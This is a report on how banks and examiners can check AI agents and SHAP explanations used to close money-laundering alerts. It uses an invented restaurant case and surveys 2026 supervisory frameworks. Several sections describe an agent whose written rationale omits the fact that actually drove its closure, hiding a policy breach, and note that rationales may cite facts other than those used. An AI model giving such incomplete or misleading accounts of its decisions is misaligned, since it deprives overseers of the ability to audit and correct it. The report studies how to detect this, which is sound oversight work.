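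The most similar trial of alert review comes from computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how Microsoft tested its Security Copilot assistant on 149 novice analysts. With the assistant, they worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and the participants knew whether they had the assistant. Microsoft also tested the assistant as a whole, so the results don't show whether its explanations helped.

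*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an agent that could disagree with a fraud model and justify this in writing. The paper concludes that a coherent rationale led to misplaced confidence and was not evidence of better judgement. It recommends measuring reliance on an output separately from reliance on its explanation. For an alert, that means measuring how many analysts accept the agent's disposition without a rationale, and how many more accept it with one.

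### Deciding before reading the explanation

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways to stop people accepting wrong advice. Designers can encourage users to examine the evidence themselves, or help them understand how reliable the system is, for example with explanations or a stated level of certainty. Given the results with doctors, a bank shouldn't assume that explanations will stop its analysts accepting wrong advice.

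The bank staff interviewed for *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) described an arrangement that keeps the model "completely invisible to investigators". The model closes some alerts automatically, and investigators decide the rest without its help and write their own closing comments. This keeps the model from influencing their judgement, but also deprives them of any useful clues it might have provided.

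A less drastic approach is to have the analyst record a provisional disposition before reading the agent's rationale. This won't prevent every mistake, since physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had recorded their own answers first and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. But the bank would at least know which dispositions changed after the analyst read the rationale, and could review those alerts.

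### How far these results apply to money laundering

Researchers can check decisions more easily in card-fraud experiments than in money-laundering ones, because cardholders usually dispute fraudulent charges. Money laundering produces no such complaint, so a bank may never learn whether a customer it reported was laundering money, and it is even less likely to find out about a customer whose alert it closed.

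Agreement between analysts can be a badly misleading substitute for accuracy. Suppose 100 customers each trigger one alert, and 20 of them are laundering money. Two analysts working independently each judge 80% of the launderers and 80% of the honest customers correctly, so they agree on about 68 alerts. If both instead read persuasive rationales for closing every alert and close them all, they agree on all 100 and are still right 80% of the time, but each catches none of the launderers instead of 16.

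The costs of mistakes differ too. The retailer could estimate the cost of a missed fraud from the price of the purchase. A missed launderer may cost the bank nothing until a regulator or the police discover the case, while an unnecessary escalation uses staff time immediately. A bank would have to decide how to weigh these two mistakes before judging whether explanations had improved its analysts' decisions.

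The results on speed are the least likely to carry over to money-laundering alerts. Ten extra seconds are a lot when an analyst reviews a purchase in under a minute, but they hardly matter in an investigation that takes an hour. SHAP might even save time by showing the analyst which month of transactions to examine in a long file.

The lack of improvement in accuracy is more likely to carry over, because in both settings SHAP explains a model's score and adds no new facts about the customer. This is still uncertain, because the retailer's analysts reviewed purchases with middling scores, where the model was least sure, while a bank's alerts are often the cases its model scores highest. People might use explanations differently when the score is usually right.

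A bank could test agent rationales, like SHAP narratives, by showing them for a random half of the alerts while showing the agent's disposition for all. It could use old alerts whose outcomes it later learned from the police, and realistic invented cases. Some of the dispositions would have to be wrong, because the main danger is that a rationale leads analysts to accept a wrong closure. If analysts accept 35% of wrong closures without a rationale, the bank would need about 370 reviews of wrong closures in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%.

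## What an examiner can read and check

An examiner often sees an alert long after the bank closed it, and has to judge the decision from the file. The FFIEC manual tells US examiners to focus on whether a bank has an effective process for deciding what to report, and to use individual decisions to test that process. For each alert in the sample, the examiner needs to know which facts the bank relied on, why it chose the disposition, whether it followed its own policy, and whether it would reach the same decision again from the same file.

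The customer usually can't do this checking. The Dutch Banking Association notes that the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation limits what banks can tell customers about their monitoring systems, because the details could help criminals evade them. The regulation takes over from Dutch law in July 2027. The association also cites a Dutch court case in which Bunq's duty to fight money laundering outweighed a customer's request for a detailed explanation of the bank's model. A restaurant owner whom a bank wrongly suspects may therefore never see the SHAP values or the rationale, and so be unable to point out a mistake in them.

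### Three explanations of the restaurant's alert

Suppose the restaurant's file contains a SHAP chart, a SHAP narrative and the agent's rationale for closing the alert, that the cash fits the restaurant trade. This is what each one offers the examiner:

| What the examiner needs | SHAP chart | SHAP narrative | Agent rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts relied on | The features behind the score | The same features in words, perhaps with errors or additions | The facts the agent cited, which may not be the ones it used |
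| The reason for the disposition | Nothing | Nothing | A stated reason |
| Whether the bank followed its policy | Nothing | Nothing | Only what the agent chose to mention |
| Whether the decision would be the same again | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The chart is more useful than it looks from the table, because it lists concerns that a good decision should have dealt with. The rationale does not address the pass-through money (P) or the new account (N), so an examiner can criticise the closure without knowing how the agent reached that decision. The criticism would be stronger if the file also gave the scores with each feature removed.

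The narrative adds little for an examiner who has the chart, and an examiner without the chart is worse off because they have nothing to compare the narrative with.

To find out whether the bank followed its policy, the examiner should start with the agent's log instead of any of the three explanations. If the policy requires a search for whoever received the restaurant's money, the log will show whether the agent made that search. The examiner can rely on that record even if the rationale contradicts it. The log is less helpful for rules about how to weigh evidence, because it shows what the agent retrieved but not how the agent used it.

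### A rationale that passes its review

An article in the Colorado Bankers Association's magazine sums up what examiners expect of AI as explainability, accountability and auditability. By explainability it means being able to state which inputs informed an output, which sources the system consulted and why the conclusion holds. A bank could turn this into a checklist for reviewing rationales, and the restaurant's would do well:

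| Review question | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rationale name the inputs? | The cash deposits and the customer's trade | Pass |
| Does it cite a source? | The trade description in the customer file | Pass |
| Does the source support the statement? | The customer is a restaurant | Pass |
| Does the reason support the disposition? | Restaurants often deposit cash, which is a reason to close | Pass |

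In the invented removal test, however, most of the closures depended on the expected turnover, which the rationale never mentions. The checklist misses this because it covers why the conclusion holds rather than why the agent reached it.

The omission can also hide a breach of policy. Suppose further tests confirm that the agent compared the deposits with the expected turnover, which the owner supplied. Suppose also that the bank's policy forbids closing an alert on a new account based on the owner's figure unless a document such as a tax return supports it. The restaurant's file has no such document, so the agent broke the rule. But a reviewer who compares the rationale with the policy will find no problem, since the policy doesn't forbid closing an alert because the customer is a restaurant.

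A stricter examiner might fail this rationale for ignoring P and N. The bank could then require the agent to comment on every feature in the SHAP chart. The next rationale might add that the fast payments went to food suppliers and that the restaurant opened in March. This would be an improvement, because the examiner could check both facts. But the new rationale could still omit the turnover, and its apparent thoroughness would make the omission hard to notice.

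Reading more files won't reliably show an examiner which rationales omit the main reason for a closure. Suppose 10% of the agent's closures depend mainly on a fact that the rationale omits. A random sample of 50 closures has a 99.5% chance of including at least one, but an examiner who only reads the files may not recognise it. Someone would have to rerun the agent on the sampled files with items removed. Even if those tests worked perfectly and found no such case among the 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

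### Deciding the same file again

Examiners can learn something about consistency by comparing similar files. Suppose two of the bank's customers are restaurants with almost identical files. The agent closed one alert, giving the reason "the cash fits the trade", and escalated the other, giving the reason "the money leaves within two days". Both statements are true of both restaurants, so neither explains why the agent treated them differently. Either the rationales left out the fact that made the difference, or there was no such fact and the agent would sometimes close and sometimes escalate either file.

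Human analysts are inconsistent too, and they can also write tidy reasons after the fact. An examiner can question an analyst, but the analyst can't decide the restaurant's alert again without remembering the first decision. Agents have an advantage here, because a bank that kept the file and still has access to the model can rerun the agent as often as it likes, each time from scratch.

The bank could also check for consistency before it closes an alert. For example, it could run the agent five times and send the alert to a person unless all five runs close it. If the runs are independent, an alert that the agent closes 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing, while one that it closes 70% of the time has only a 17% chance. The examiner would then see five dispositions in the file instead of one. This check takes five times as much computing and creates some unnecessary work for analysts.

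Passing this check wouldn't show that the closure was right, because an agent that always closes alerts when the owner has stated a high turnover would pass every time.

### What the Dutch banks recommend

The Dutch Banking Association's paper distinguishes between the people who need an explanation of a monitoring model:

| Reader | What they need to understand | Suggested material |
|---|---|---|
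| Analysts | Why the model raised an alert | Detailed explanations of single scores, general documentation, work instructions |
| Owners of the risk or the model | When the model does and doesn't raise alerts, overall and case by case | Explanations of single scores and of the whole model, detailed documentation, monitoring |
| Compliance staff | Whether the bank follows its policy and the model meets its design requirements | Explanations of the whole model, analysis of the risks it doesn't cover, monitoring |
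| Developers, validators and regulators | How the model and its code work, and how the model should behave in use | Technical documentation, both kinds of explanation, monitoring |

The paper groups regulators with developers, which suits a specialist inspecting the model. An examiner with a sample of closed alerts has different questions. The paper covers checking single cases under the model's owners and checking policy under compliance staff, so this examiner also needs the material for those two groups.

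For a single score, the paper suggests showing the main features and their contributions. Its example is a score of 0.97 with three groups of features that contribute 80%, 15% and 3%. Percentages are easy to read, but they don't show which reference population was used. In this format, the restaurant's chart would show 52% for P, 27% for N and 20% for the cash deposits (C). If the bank compared the restaurant with other new accounts instead, the chart would show 77%, 0% and 23%. With SHAP values in points, the examiner could at least tell from the starting score that the comparison had changed.

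SHAP values are also of little use for finding launderers the model missed. The paper warns that when a customer's score is too low to raise an alert, an explanation of the score doesn't properly reflect the suspicious behaviour, so people have to work out which risk the model missed. An examiner who samples only alerts will never see these customers. The paper recommends below-the-line testing, in which a bank investigates some customers who scored under the threshold. In the invented example, the bank might investigate a customer with P, C and an old account, who scores 45.

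The paper distinguishes the narratives people write to justify their decisions on alerts from the features and relative importance that machine-learning models give. Agents make this distinction less clear because they are machine-learning models that write narratives. An agent's rationale looks like an analyst's, so an examiner may well review it as if an analyst had written it and never ask for the tests that suit a model.

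### What American supervisors ask for

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, released an AI Supervisory Framework. According to the release, carried by Targeted News Service, the framework helps state examiners assess how banks and other financial companies use AI and what risks this brings. It gives examiners questions, documents and risk tiers to use, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to the same article. The framework covers generative AI, which includes the language models behind agents, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

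By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes more concrete expectations for documenting how banks use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. Such documents can show that a bank approved its agent to close alerts and made someone responsible for it. An examiner also needs the records of the restaurant's alert to find out why the agent closed it.

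In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, issued a framework for its own examiners. *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US government's new term for AI, has sections on testing, on documentation and auditability, and on internal audit. It imposes no new requirements on banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

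In this framework, the factors a bank may consider when deciding how risky a use of AI is include explainability, how much the system does on its own, and whether its decisions can be reversed. Closing an alert may look less risky than it is because the decision can be reversed. The bank can always reopen the alert, but somebody needs a reason to, and a convincing rationale for closing it makes that less likely.

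The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves each output before the bank uses it and a person who monitors the system and can step in. In the first case, the bank should have a record of what the analyst read and approved for the restaurant's alert. In the second, nobody may have looked at this alert, and the examiner would have to ask how the bank chooses which closures to check.

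Morrison Foerster also reports the OCC's concern that AI's complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an earlier OCC report listed "lack of explainability" and validation among the challenges of advanced AI, and the industry's validation methods are still changing. An examiner therefore has no standard test of faithfulness to apply to a bank's rationales. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the federal guidance on model risk, which regulators revised in April 2026, is not enforceable and leaves out generative and agentic AI.

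### Testing the examiners

The experiments on whether explanations improve decisions tested students, fraud analysts and doctors, among others, but not bank examiners. Examiners might do better than the analysts because they have more time and are looking for faults, or worse because they see a finished file in which everything supports the decision.

A supervisor could test whether examiners can spot unfaithful rationales by reading them, using closed alerts that the bank has already rerun with items removed. Half of the rationales would name the fact that most affected the decision, and the other half would omit it. Examiners would read the files and pick the rationales they distrust. If they did no better than chance, reading rationales would be a poor way to find unfaithful ones, even for experienced examiners. A second group could do the same task with the complete evidence and the agent's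 log, to show whether those records help.

### A file that someone else can check

US banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, so for most closed alerts, keeping a file that allows all these checks would be voluntary. Storage is cheap, because at 200 kilobytes of text per alert, a million alerts need 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Privacy is a stronger objection than storage cost, because the bank would be keeping extra copies of its customers' financial records. The OCC's framework mentions limiting the data that banks collect and deciding how long to keep it. A bank could restrict access to the copies and delete them after a fixed period.

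The bank should also rerun a sample of alerts soon after deciding them, while the model is still available.

To check the restaurant's SHAP values, a second party would need the following:

| What the bank keeps | What the second party can check |
|---|---|
| The transactions behind each feature | Whether the money really left within 48 hours, and whether the bank counted each payment once |
| The score model and the alert threshold at the time | The score of 80 and the threshold of 50 |
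| The reference customer, the definition of an absent feature and the scale | The starting score of 10 and the SHAP values of 36.7, 19.2 and 14.2 |
| The scores with each feature removed | That the alert needed P (25 without it) and N (45), but not C (60) |

For the SHAP narrative, the second party would also need these:

| What the bank keeps | What the second party can check |
|---|---|
| The full table of SHAP values | Whether the text has the order, direction and size of each effect right, and how many of the 70 points it covers |
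| The prompt, including the definition of each feature | Whether "new account" means the same in the text as in the score model |
| The original text and any later edits | Whether the language model or an analyst added a remark about the owner's motives |
| A source for anything that isn't in the SHAP table | Whether there is any evidence for that remark |

The agent's rationale needs the longest list:

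| What the bank keeps | What the second party can check |
|---|---|
| A copy of everything the agent read | That the file contained an expected turnover, which the rationale doesn't mention |
| A log of the agent's searches and their results | Whether it looked up who received the money |
| The bank's policy at the time | Whether the agent could close the alert because of the owner's own turnover figure |
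| The exact model, instructions, tools and settings | Whether the agent closes the same file again, if the model is still available |
| The results of any reruns | How much the disposition depended on the expected turnover and on the trade description |
| Every draft, and any messages from analysts | Whether somebody asked for a different reason or a different disposition |
| A record of who made the decision and what they had read | Whether an analyst approved the closure or the agent acted alone |
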